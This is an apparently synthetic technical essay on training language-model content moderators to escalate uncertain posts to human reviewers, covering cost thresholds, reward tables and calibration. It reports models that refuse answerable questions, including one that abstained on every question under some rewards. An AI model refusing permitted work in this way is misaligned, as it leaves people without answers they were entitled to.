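# Rewarding Abstention and Escalation to Human Reviewers in Language-Model Moderation

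## When handing a case to a human reviewer pays

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform keeps up and which it takes down. Each platform writes a content policy. For a long time, people applied the policy by reading posts one at a time, with help from classifiers, which are small statistical models trained on thousands of hand-labelled examples. Large language models now do a growing part of the job. The model, called the moderator, takes the policy and a post as input and returns a verdict, keep or remove, often with a paragraph of reasons.

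The moderator can also abstain, meaning it gives no verdict. An abstention that sends the post to a human reviewer is called an escalation. A moderator that never escalates will repeat its mistakes across millions of posts, but escalating every case saves nobody any work. The right rate of escalation can largely be calculated from the harm errors do and the cost of reviews. Getting a model to escalate at that rate is harder, because a common way of training language models rewards a guess at least as much as an admission of doubt.

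### From the post to the review queue

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, contrasts two ways of automating a moderation policy. In the older one, annotators label posts according to written guidelines and engineers train a classifier on the labels, so the classifier learns the policy only through examples. In the newer one, the policy text goes directly into the prompt, and a rule can be changed quickly by editing the text. Training on thousands of labels averages out some of the ambiguity in a rule, but prompting has no comparable step, and even switching from paragraphs to bullet points can change a model's output.

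Such a system usually checks a post first with something cheaper than a language model. Running a large model on every post is slow and expensive, so platforms tend to reserve it for ambiguous posts that smaller models handle badly, according to the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal Moderation via Policy-Aligned Reasoning and Hierarchical Labeling* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, which has a broad first filter, followed by a layer of models and then human review. In the model layer, a two-billion-parameter model separates safe posts from risky ones, and a seven-billion-parameter model classifies the risky ones with the rules in its prompt.

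Next, a program assembles the prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, includes a template with an instruction, the post and its images, the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts, and the policy broken into steps. The model writes out its reasoning, then fills in a few fields in a fixed format that other software can read, ending with the verdict.

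A routing rule uses the verdict and any accompanying measure of confidence to determine whether the platform acts on the verdict or sends the post to a review queue. A human reviewer reads each queued post against the policy and decides. The moderator's coverage is the share of cases it decides itself. Kath and colleagues describe language models that help reviewers by summarising long threads and video transcripts and drafting explanations grounded in the policy.

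### Missing evidence, policy gaps and disputed cases

A twelve-second video shows a man pouring a clear liquid into a teenager's cup. If the liquid is vodka, the post breaks the rule on underage drinking, and if it is water, the post breaks no rule. The rule is clear, but the video doesn't show what the liquid is. Meta's *Policies* allow for such posts. The company's Community Standards list content that "requires additional information or context to enforce on" separately from content that is not allowed.

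Suppose a policy bans advertisements for nicotine products but expressly allows posts that help people quit smoking, and a shop advertises nicotine pouches as a way to quit. The post contains every relevant fact, but one rule bans it and the other allows it. This is a policy gap, a case that the written policy does not settle, either because its rules conflict or because no rule covers it.

In a disputed case, reviewers disagree even though they know the context and the rule. For example, a comedian jokes about her own ethnic group under a policy that bans demeaning people for their ethnicity. The reviewers all know who she is and have read the policy, but half think she is mocking a stereotype and half think she is repeating it. Kath and colleagues cite evidence that such disagreement is common when abuse is implied rather than stated. In one large dataset of mostly implicit toxicity, annotators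 agreed only moderately on what was harmful. In another study, what people labelled as harmful varied systematically with their psychological traits.

These distinctions matter because a reviewer contributes something different in each case. When evidence is missing, she helps only if she can get it, for example by opening the account or understanding the language. When the policy has a gap, her ruling settles one post, while amending the policy would settle every post like it. When the case is disputed, she adds one more opinion, and it is not obvious what would count as a correct decision. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues on related grounds that putting a policy in a prompt is not enough, since moderation also requires deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's wider values.

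Some systems ask the model to say why it can't decide a case. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, give it four possible outputs: no, yes, inconclusive evidence and inconclusive definition. Cases that lack evidence go to senior reviewers, and cases that the policy leaves open prompt a change in the guidelines or further training. Their scheme has no output for disputed cases. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) addresses these by having several model agents judge the same post and comparing their reasons as well as their conclusions. The pattern of agreement among the agents was better than measures of overall uncertainty at identifying posts on which human annotators had disagreed.

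### Why a reward for right verdicts favours guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to the same prompt, and a program scores each one. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model has no example answer to copy, so only the score, or reward, distinguishes good responses from bad ones.

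The simplest reward gives 1 for a right verdict and 0 for anything else, including abstention. If the moderator's verdict is right with probability p, deciding has an expected reward of p, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. The incentive to guess is stronger in moderation than in most question answering because there are only two verdicts, keep and remove, and a coin toss between them has an expected reward of 0.5.

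Both Meta and Xiaohongshu use group relative policy optimisation, which takes each response's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong verdict or an escalation earns 0, a moderator that responds to one post with four right verdicts, three wrong ones and one escalation has an average reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each right verdict then scores +1, while the escalation scores −1, the same as the wrong verdicts, and training makes all four less likely. When a post is so hard that all seven verdicts are wrong, every reward is 0 and the training step changes nothing, so escalation becomes no more likely even there.

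Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that when a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the language model believes about the answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they list grade this way. Their follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets over three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. Yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy. The argument depends only on the scoring rule, so it applies to any moderator trained under that rule, even though judging hate speech is very different from answering trivia questions.

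### Training towards a verdict at Meta

In a large December 2025 study, Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train moderation models of seven and eight billion parameters from the open Qwen family. The three training tasks came from Meta's production data, and each was a yes-or-no question about whether content violates a policy. The researchers found early on that rewarding the models only for matching the expert's label was not enough. The models' explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and often contained only the label.

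The researchers combined four equally weighted rewards. The model gets an accuracy reward when its final label matches the expert's, a format reward when its reasoning and answer follow the required structure, and a length reward when its reasoning stays within a target range. For the rubric reward, another language model or a human annotator grades whether the reasoning follows the instructions and applies the policy's criteria correctly.

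On one task this raised the F1 score of the eight-billion-parameter model from 0.49, with accuracy and format rewards alone, to 0.61. (F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) The seven-billion-parameter model went from 0.47 to 0.60. The published uncertainty ranges overlap (0.41 to 0.58 against 0.51 to 0.71 for the larger model), so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The saving in labels is perhaps more striking, since models trained only by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models trained by imitation on tens of thousands. That saving matters because expert reviewers at Meta produce only a few hundred labels a week, after a couple of months of training.

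The moderator cannot abstain in this design. The study defines two labels, violation and non-violation, the verdict field takes true or false, and none of the four rewards gives credit for leaving a case open. A response that put "unclear" in the verdict field would lose the accuracy reward and probably the format reward too. A wrong but well-formed verdict would keep the format reward, so abstaining is likely to score worse than being wrong.

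A platform could still use a model's uncertainty after training. Meta's system computes a probability of violation and compares it with a threshold, and a platform could instead set two thresholds and send everything between them to reviewers. This works only if the probabilities spread out between 0 and 1, but Liu and colleagues found that theirs clustered at the two ends, because the written reasoning had already settled the label before the model gave it. They found that averaging over several separately sampled lines of reasoning moved some of the probability back towards the middle. Having the model decide, check specific points of evidence and then decide again helped much more on one task, where the share of violations caught at 90% precision (nine in ten flags correct) rose from 0.05 to 0.59.

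### The cost threshold

Suppose that a wrong verdict costs the platform c_mis and a review costs c_rev, and that the reviewer is always right. If the moderator decides, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_mis. If it escalates, the cost is c_rev for certain. Escalating is cheaper when

p < 1 − c_rev/c_mis.

The right-hand side is the cost threshold, and the policy of abstaining below it is also known as Chow's rule. If an error has a loss of 10 and a review has a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.90. A verdict that is 95% likely to be right has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss from a review, so it should stand. At 80%, the expected loss rises to 2, so the case should go to a reviewer.

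DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that no other threshold has as low an expected cost if the model's estimates of p are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of the verdicts given 80% confidence are right. They also work out the effect of a steady bias. A moderator that overstates its probability of being right by ten points, and escalates when its stated probability is below 0.90, actually decides every case where the true probability is above 0.80. When the true probability is 0.82, it accepts an expected error cost of 1.8 to avoid a review that costs 1.

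Their model takes the human's preference as the truth, which makes the reviewer right by definition. Reviewers on a real platform make mistakes. Let e be the probability that the reviewer gets the case wrong. Escalating now costs c_rev + e × c_mis, and the threshold drops to

1 − e − c_rev/c_mis.

With the same costs of 10 and 1 and a reviewer error rate of 8%, the confidence threshold below which escalation is worthwhile falls from 0.90 to 0.82. The formula should use the reviewers' error rate on the cases that reach the queue. If those cases are harder than average, an error rate measured on ordinary posts will be too low.

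When there are only two possible verdicts and both kinds of error cost the same, a calibrated moderator never has to act on a verdict with p below 0.5, because it can switch to the other one. The moderator therefore escalates no cases if the threshold is 0.5 or less. Even if reviewers are perfect, escalation can be worthwhile only when a review costs less than half as much as an error.

In the only worked-out cost ratio from a moderation business, a review costs too much relative to an error to be worthwhile. Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Zefr, based the cost of a review on the reviewer's time and hourly wage, and the cost of an error on the revenue lost when customers leave. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.36, at which reversing the verdict would have a lower expected cost than either accepting it or paying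 for a review.

Their system still escalates many cases, partly, it seems, because the paper's cost formula counts each caught error twice. The formula charges the platform for each missed error and also subtracts the same amount for each one caught, which raises the break-even point from 0.36 to 0.68. The best threshold on their validation data was near 0.5. The reported savings also call for caution. For GPT-4o mini on a text benchmark, the paper gives a total cost of 38 dollars with 148 escalations, compared with 127 dollars for accepting every verdict. But 127 dollars spread over the test set's 150 errors puts the cost of an error at about 85 cents and of a review at about 54 cents. At that price the reviews alone would cost about 80 dollars, so no platform's actual bill would be 38 dollars. The method may still pick better cases than its rivals do.

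### Writing the threshold as a reward

A training reward can carry the same threshold. Let a right verdict earn 1, a wrong verdict lose L, and an escalation earn r. This is a three-way reward. Deciding earns p − L(1 − p) on average, and escalating is better when r exceeds that, which happens when

p < (L + r)/(1 + L).

With L = 4 and r = 0, the threshold is 0.8. Raising r to 0.5 raises it to 0.9. In units of reward, c_mis corresponds to 1 + L, the gap between a right and a wrong verdict, and c_rev corresponds to 1 − r, the gap between a right verdict and an escalation. At L = 4 and r = 0.5, these gaps are 5 and 0.5, the same ten-to-one ratio as before.

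Different values of L and r can give the same threshold. L = 9 with r = 0 also gives 0.9, and so does L = 0 with r = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues use both forms for tests. In their 2025 paper, they set r to 0 and the penalty for an error to t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence above which a model should answer. (The paper mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75; the formula gives 3.) In the 2026 article, they drop the penalty and give a score of t for abstaining, which leads to the same choices.

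Some scoring rules that encourage abstention on open questions give a moderation model no reason to escalate. Kalai and colleagues mention a "net score" of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for abstaining, under which a model gains by abstaining only when its confidence is below 0.5. On a question with hundreds of possible answers, confidence in the best guess is often that low. A calibrated moderator choosing between keep and remove always has a confidence of at least 0.5 in the more likely option, so it would never gain by escalating under this score.

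For a penalty to teach a model to escalate, escalation must also be one of the model's possible outputs. Li and colleagues train their classifier to place risky posts in a tree of categories four levels deep. At the deepest level, a correct label earns 1 and confusing it with a neighbouring label loses 8. If the model could escalate for a reward of 0, these values would set the confidence threshold at that level to 8/9. But the model can output only a category path or "No Risk". The penalty is meant to push the model to distinguish neighbouring categories, and it does, but it cannot teach the model to hand over a post that it cannot place.

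### When one error costs more than the other

So far every wrong verdict has had the same loss, but platforms seldom weigh errors equally. Leaving up a credible threat, for example, is worse than taking down a harmless joke. Suppose the loss is 5 for leaving up a violating post, 1 for a wrongful removal, and 0.5 for a review, and that reviewers are always right. Let q be the probability that the post violates the policy. The expected loss is 5q for keeping the post and 1 − q for removing it. The smaller of the two is the decision risk, the expected loss of the best automatic verdict. Escalation is worthwhile when the decision risk is above 0.5.

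| Probability of violation | Cost of keeping | Cost of removing | Cost of review | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Keep |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Keep or escalate |
| 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.50 | Escalate |
| 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | Escalate |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Escalate |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Remove or escalate |
| 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Remove |

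Escalation has a higher expected reward than keeping or removing content at probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5. Its advantage is largest at 1/6, where keeping and removing have the same expected reward and escalation's is a third of a point higher.

The moderator's uncertainty is greatest when a post has an even chance of violating the policy. Human review only breaks even there, because removing the post is already a fairly low-risk precaution. At a violation probability of 0.12, the moderator should escalate the post despite being 88% confident that it is fine. At 0.60, it should remove the post without review despite being only 60% confident of a violation. A single confidence threshold gets at least one of these cases wrong, because any threshold low enough to let the 60% verdict stand also lets the 88% verdict stand.

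In general, if the loss is a for harmful content left up, b for a wrongful removal and c for a review, escalation is worthwhile when q lies between c/a and 1 − c/b, provided c is below ab/(a + b). Here that limit is 5/6, so a platform with a review loss of 0.9 should automate every decision, however unsure the moderator is. Training a moderator on these losses requires a reward with separate penalties for the two errors, such as −5 for a missed violation and −1 for a wrongful removal, with −0.5 for an escalation and 0 for a correct verdict.

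### How escalation differs from "I don't know"

Most experiments on rewarded abstention come from question answering, where the model can say "I don't know" and nobody has to follow up. In moderation, a post normally stays up if nobody rules on it, so abstaining without escalating leaves it up without anyone having decided to keep it. Getting a real decision takes a human reviewer's time.

A review takes up a reviewer's time whether or not it changes the decision. With a threshold of 0.90 and a calibrated moderator, the reviewer will agree with the moderator in about nine in ten of the cases just below the threshold. The rule can still be well set, because correcting the tenth case justifies reviewing all ten. But it has to rest on a realistic estimate of the value of reviewers' time, which, when reviewers are few, includes the value of reading other posts instead.

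The reward for an escalation is therefore less of a free choice than the reward for "I don't know". A test designer can give abstention 0 by convention and adjust the penalty for errors to taste. For a moderator, r should equal what the platform can expect from the reviewer, after paying for the review. With a review price of k and a reviewer error rate of e, that is

r = 1 − k − e(1 + L).

If L = 4 and k = 0.5, then with perfect reviewers r is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.9, as before. If reviewers get 8% of escalated cases wrong, r falls to 0.1 and the threshold to 0.82, matching the cost formula. At an error rate of 10%, the right reward for escalating is 0. At higher error rates it becomes a penalty, but escalating is still the better choice when the moderator's confidence in its own verdict is low enough.

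## The case for rewarding escalation during training

A moderator trained on a three-way reward can learn from its own successes and failures which posts are too hard for it. A routing rule added after training can use only the verdict and a confidence score. The moderator decides whether to escalate after reading the post and looking for the relevant policy rule, and it can report to the reviewer when that rule doesn't settle the case. Which posts are too hard also changes as the moderator improves. A list of hard posts drawn up before training goes out of date, whereas the reward always applies to the moderator's current responses.

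Some theory supports letting a model decide whether to abstain after it has started reasoning. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat abstention as an action that a language model can take at any point in its reasoning, for a fixed reward. They prove that a model that abstains whenever the expected reward of continuing falls below that fixed reward never does worse than one that always answers or one that decides from the question alone. The proof assumes that the expected reward is known, but in the experiments a small network estimated it from the model's internal activations. The Phi-3 model solves 16% of the competition maths problems in these experiments. When it answered only the most promising tenth, its accuracy rose to 64%, compared with 34% for the best method that used the question alone.

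A model's reasoning carries information about whether it is going wrong, but getting the model to act on that information is harder. When Davidov and colleagues fine-tuned the model itself to signal abstention, it often did no better than a model that answered everything. In content moderation, Bachar and colleagues found that written reasoning inflated the model's confidence and worsened its calibration.

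### A reward of 1, 0 and −1

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It used group relative policy optimisation, the same training method as for the Meta and Xiaohongshu moderators. This method compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same question, so nobody has to label the question as too hard. If the model gives one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, the average reward is −0.375. The abstentions score above that, so training makes them more likely. If the model later gives four right answers, one wrong one and three abstentions, the average is +0.375 and training makes abstaining less likely.

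The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B answering factual questions from CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The rewards in the table are for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, in that order.

| Rewards in training | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8 | 7.7 | 43.5 |
| 1, −1, −1 | 60.3 | 0.2 | 39.5 |
| 1, −0.5, −1 | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 |
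| 1, 0, −1 | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| 1, 0.5, −1 | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 |

The 1, 0, −1 reward lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20 points, compared with a reward that treats abstentions as errors. On questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time.

Wei and colleagues judge 0 to be the best reward for abstaining because they score a model by right answers minus wrong ones. A platform that weighs outcomes differently would choose a different reward. If a wrong verdict loses 4 points and an escalation earns 0.5, as in the earlier example, the last three rows score about −42, −9 and +4 per hundred questions, so the highest abstention reward gives the best result.

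The best evidence for rewards over imitation comes from a test on school maths problems, which were not in the training data. The untrained model got 83% of them right. A model trained to imitate "I don't know" answers on questions it used to get wrong abstained on 91% of the maths problems. The reward-trained model abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. Wei and colleagues also tried giving a reward of 1 for abstaining on a fixed list of questions that the model had failed in all of 256 attempts before training. Average right-minus-wrong scores fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2, which they attribute to the list staying the same while the model changed.

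This reward would not work unchanged in moderation because it is the "net score" that gives a calibrated moderator no reason to escalate. A platform would need a larger penalty for errors or a positive reward for escalating. If correct verdicts earn 1 and wrong ones earn −1, an escalation reward of 0.8 makes escalating the better choice whenever the moderator's confidence is below 0.9. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the credit for abstaining according to the share of attempted answers that were right. The adjustment is zero when that share is 50%, so it strengthens the incentive on either side of 50% but leaves the threshold there. This method beat the plain reward on 17 of 31 datasets, in a single training run.

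Among the questions Wei and colleagues tested, those most like a choice between keep and remove name two candidates and ask, for example, which is larger. They cut errors on these questions from 39.8% to 16.5%, with the model abstaining on 14.6%. However, the percentages are consistent with a set of only about a hundred questions, and a calibrated model would have gained nothing by abstaining on them.

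### What happens as the reward for abstaining rises

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know". They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

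| Reward for abstaining | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

With an abstention reward of 0.3, Qwen made 17 fewer errors per hundred questions than before training, but also gave 17 fewer right answers. In moderation, that would mean about 34 extra reviews to catch 17 errors, which is well worth it if one error is as bad as ten reviews. But with a reward of 0, Qwen gave ten fewer right answers than the untrained model and made as many errors. Granite's behavior changed far more sharply, and at 0.3 it abstained on every question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind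 of collapse. The test set had only about 100 questions, so a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about five points, and small differences between rows mean little.

The same reward did not teach Granite to abstain on Hendrycks Math, a set of hard problems with free-form answers. Before training, the model abstained on only 0.03% of them, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it got 66% right and 34% wrong, with no abstentions.

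Jha and colleagues avoided this problem by first fine-tuning the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model got 35% of problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They compare this with the untrained model, which got 54% wrong. The result is much less impressive when compared with the model that had reinforcement learning alone, because it made only 8 fewer errors per hundred problems and gave 31 fewer right answers. The same problem would arise with a moderator that has only ever output "keep" or "remove". It needs some examples of escalation before a reward can reinforce escalating, and those examples may reduce its accuracy.

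### Rewarding an account of what is missing

A reviewer who knows why a post is in her queue can start with the right question. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to explain why it abstains. One of their problems is to find x² + y, with no definition of y. The right response is to say "I don't know" and point out that y is missing.

On unanswerable questions, Liang and colleagues gave the model 0.3 for abstaining, another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing, and nothing for attempting an answer. A second model checked the explanation against a reference. On answerable questions, the model received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for abstaining. To test the effect of this penalty, they also trained versions in which abstaining scored −0.5 or carried no penalty.

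| Penalty for abstaining on answerable questions | Right answers (%) | False refusals (%) | Abstained on unanswerable questions (%) | Abstained and said correctly what was missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| −0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 50.4 |
| −1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

The first two columns of results cover answerable questions, where any abstention counts as a false refusal. Without a penalty for false refusals, the model refused more than a third of these questions. A half-point penalty produced most of the improvement. Doubling the penalty cut false refusals by another 2.4 percentage points without changing accuracy.

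The penalty matters because it makes abstaining worthwhile on fewer questions. When the final model attempts an answerable question, it is right about 72% of the time, and when it abstains on an unanswerable one, it correctly explains what is missing about 81% of the time. Let a be the probability that a question has an answer. Leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting, the expected reward is 0.72a for answering and 0.87(1 − a) − a for abstaining, so abstaining is better only when a is below about 0.34. Without the penalty, that threshold would be about 0.55.

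The reward for explanations had a smaller effect than the headline figure suggests. Imitating worked examples, before any reinforcement learning, had already brought the rate of correct explanations to 37.0%. Reinforcement learning without the explanation reward raised it to 50.2%. Including the reward raised it to 55.1%, while false refusals rose from 17.2% to 20.4%.

A moderation team could use the explanation reward but should not use the −1 penalty for admitting doubt on answerable questions. A wrong answer to such a question scores 0, so when the model can't find the answer, guessing always scores higher than admitting doubt. A moderation model trained this way would learn to spot gaps in the policy, but it would also learn to guess on every hard post that the policy covers.

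### Rewarding the steps before the verdict

Suppose a moderator says that the video doesn't show what is in the teenager's cup, but removes the post for underage drinking anyway. If the reference label is "remove", the moderator gets full reward for a guess. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) addresses this by rewarding each reasoning step. Its model first describes an image, then judges whether the description supports a conclusion, and then responds.

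A small reward model scores each step. Reddy and colleagues trained it on 3,000 written examples, half of which contained a deliberate error in the description or the judgement. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on the same examples, with only the final response labelled. They used each reward model to train a two-billion-parameter Qwen model. The test set had 931 pairs of an ambiguous image and a request. A response counted as correct only if the model declined because the image was ambiguous, so confident refusals and confident help both counted as wrong.

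The model succeeded on 61.55% of the pairs with step rewards and 48.34% with outcome rewards, compared with 48.66% before training. On clear images, it scored about 54% with either reward. Step rewards raised the score of a larger model, Gemma 4 E4B, from 58.97% to 63.59%, while outcome rewards lowered it to 55.42%. The Qwen model abstained on 0.3% of clear, safe images before training, 4.8% after training with step rewards, and 11.7% after training with outcome rewards.

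The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Under the first rubric, outcome rewards did not appear to increase Qwen's abstention on ambiguous images. When the same judge model regraded the responses under a different rubric, the results showed an increase from 21.8% to 72.5%. Three commercial language models chose the ambiguous test images, and one of them also graded the responses. No human checked the selection or the grades. Each figure comes from a single run.

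Step rewards would fit moderation fairly easily once the moderator can escalate. A rubric reward like the one Liu and colleagues used at Meta could add a check on whether the evidence is sufficient.

### A reward table for moderation

No published study appears to have trained a content moderator with a reward for escalating. The evidence for doing so comes from work on factual questions, exams, maths problems and requests about images. Two studies come close. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned a model to escalate on several tasks, including judging toxic comments on Wikipedia, and it made only one error, on a case exactly at break-even. But the model learned by imitating worked cost calculations, and the prompt gave it the probability of being right, which a real moderator would have to estimate. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on 4,270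 past conversations to train a customer-support agent that can hand a conversation over. *BLM-Guard* (2026) rewards a moderator of video advertisements for correct labels, sound reasoning and proper format, much as Meta does.

The table below sketches one such reward. It keeps the earlier values of 1 for a right verdict, −4 for a wrong one and 0.5 for an escalation, and assumes that reviewers are always right. A post is ambiguous if the policy settles it once a reviewer has found a missing fact, and uncovered if it falls into a policy gap.

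| Post | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous | 1 | −4 | 0.5, or 0.7 if the moderator names the missing fact |
| Uncovered | None exists | −1.5 for any verdict | 0.5, or 0.9 if the moderator names the gap |

The bonuses reflect the value of a good explanation. Naming the missing fact saves the reviewer time, and naming a gap in the policy also helps whoever amends it. A post the policy doesn't cover has no right verdict yet, and the eventual ruling could go either way, so the table scores any verdict −1.5, the average of 1 and −4. Escalating a clear post still earns 0.5 because the review costs the same as any other. Scoring it −1 instead, as Liang and colleagues do, would lower the confidence threshold for giving a verdict on clear posts from 0.9 to 0.6.

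One rule bans the earlier advertisement for nicotine pouches as a way to quit smoking, and another allows it. The moderator doesn't know which row the post belongs to. Suppose it puts the chance of a policy gap at 40%, and is 95% sure that "remove" is right if there is no gap. Removing the post then earns 0.6 × 0.75 − 0.4 × 1.5 = −0.15 on average, while escalating and naming the conflict between the two rules earns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. If the moderator were certain that the policy covered the post, removal would earn 0.75 and escalation 0.5. Escalation earns more on average once the chance of a gap exceeds about 9%.

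In training, the post carries the label "uncovered". Suppose the moderator's eight responses are five removals, two escalations that explain the conflict and one that gives no reason. The average reward is −0.65. Group relative policy optimisation then scores each removal −0.77, the escalation without a reason +1.04 and each of the two with a reason +1.40. Training therefore makes removal less likely and escalation more likely, especially escalation that gives the reviewer a reason.

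### Where the labels could come from

The first row of the table needs only a reference verdict for each post. The other two need someone to mark posts as ambiguous or uncovered. Reviewers could do this while they label, but their certainty is a poor guide to whether the moderator has enough information to decide. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* notes that human operators' replies may rest on information the agent cannot access. A reviewer who opened the account and found the answer there may mark a post as clear even though the moderator could not have settled it.

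Disagreement between models or between people is a source of escalation labels that takes less work. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes moderation models with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force. To create the labels, the Qwen team trained stricter and looser models on one half of the data, ran them on the other half, and labeled an example controversial when the two disagreed. The final model learned the label by imitation, without a reward. However, disagreement between models may only reflect how they were trained. People can disagree because of a missing fact, a policy gap, a real dispute or carelessness, and these causes call for different responses.

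A team could also create posts that the rules don't cover by taking a post with a known verdict and deleting from the prompt the rule that decides it. The model should then escalate, and the deleted rule supplies the reference explanation. However, real gaps often come from conflicts between two rules, so they may look different from gaps made by deleting a rule.

Another option is to label no posts for escalation and instead train the moderator to escalate posts it tends to get wrong, as the 1, 0, −1 reward does. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also lowers the reward for abstaining as the model's estimated success rate on a question rises, to discourage unnecessary refusals. This approach relies entirely on the reference verdicts, which are least reliable on the posts that matter most. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset whose usual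 labels are majority votes. Models trained on it were over 22 percentage points less accurate on posts the annotators disagreed on.

Even modest noise in the reference verdicts can make the reward favor escalation when the moderator is almost always right. Suppose 8% of the verdicts are wrong at random. A moderator that is right on 97% of posts then matches the verdict on only 89%, so with a threshold of 0.9 it gets more reward by escalating. At 10% noise, even a perfect moderator matches only 90% of verdicts, and deciding never has a higher expected reward than escalating.

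Mistakes in the escalation labels do similar damage. In the reward table, a verdict that is 95% likely to be right earns an average of 0.75 on a clear post. If labellers wrongly mark one in eight such posts as uncovered, that average falls to 0.47, and the moderator earns more by escalating all eight.

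## The case for a compulsory verdict with a stated confidence

Training a moderator with a reward for escalating fixes how readily it sends posts to reviewers. If half the reviewers are away a month later, the moderator still escalates at the old rate, and changing that rate requires changing the reward and retraining. The moderator could instead decide every post and state the probability that its verdict is right. A separate rule, which can be one line of code, then compares that probability with a threshold and either acts on the verdict or sends the post to a reviewer.

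If an error has a loss of 10 and a review a loss of 1, the confidence threshold for skipping review is 0.90. If reviewers become so scarce that a review has to count as 3, the threshold falls to 0.70, and an engineer only has to change one number. The same moderator can also serve rules with different stakes. With only two verdicts, 85% confidence in "keep" means a 15% probability of violation, and the platform can use that probability to work out the decision risk for any set of losses. Under the earlier losses of 5 for a missed violation, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review, a post with that probability goes to a reviewer. Under a spam rule with a loss of 1 for either error and 0.2 for a review, it stays up.

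Each review also tests the model, because the reviewer's decision can be compared with the model's verdict, which isn't possible after an abstention. If reviewers uphold 98% of the escalated verdicts and an error is as bad as ten reviews, the platform is escalating too much.

Some training mistakes are also easier to repair. In the earlier example with 8% noise in the reference verdicts, a moderator that is right on 97% of posts would learn to state 89% confidence. A team that carefully relabels a sample can find the gap and correct the stated confidences without retraining.

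All of this requires the stated probabilities to be accurate on average and to differ between easy and hard posts.

### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability that a verdict is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose a moderator's verdict on a post has a 70% chance of being right.

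| Stated probability | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

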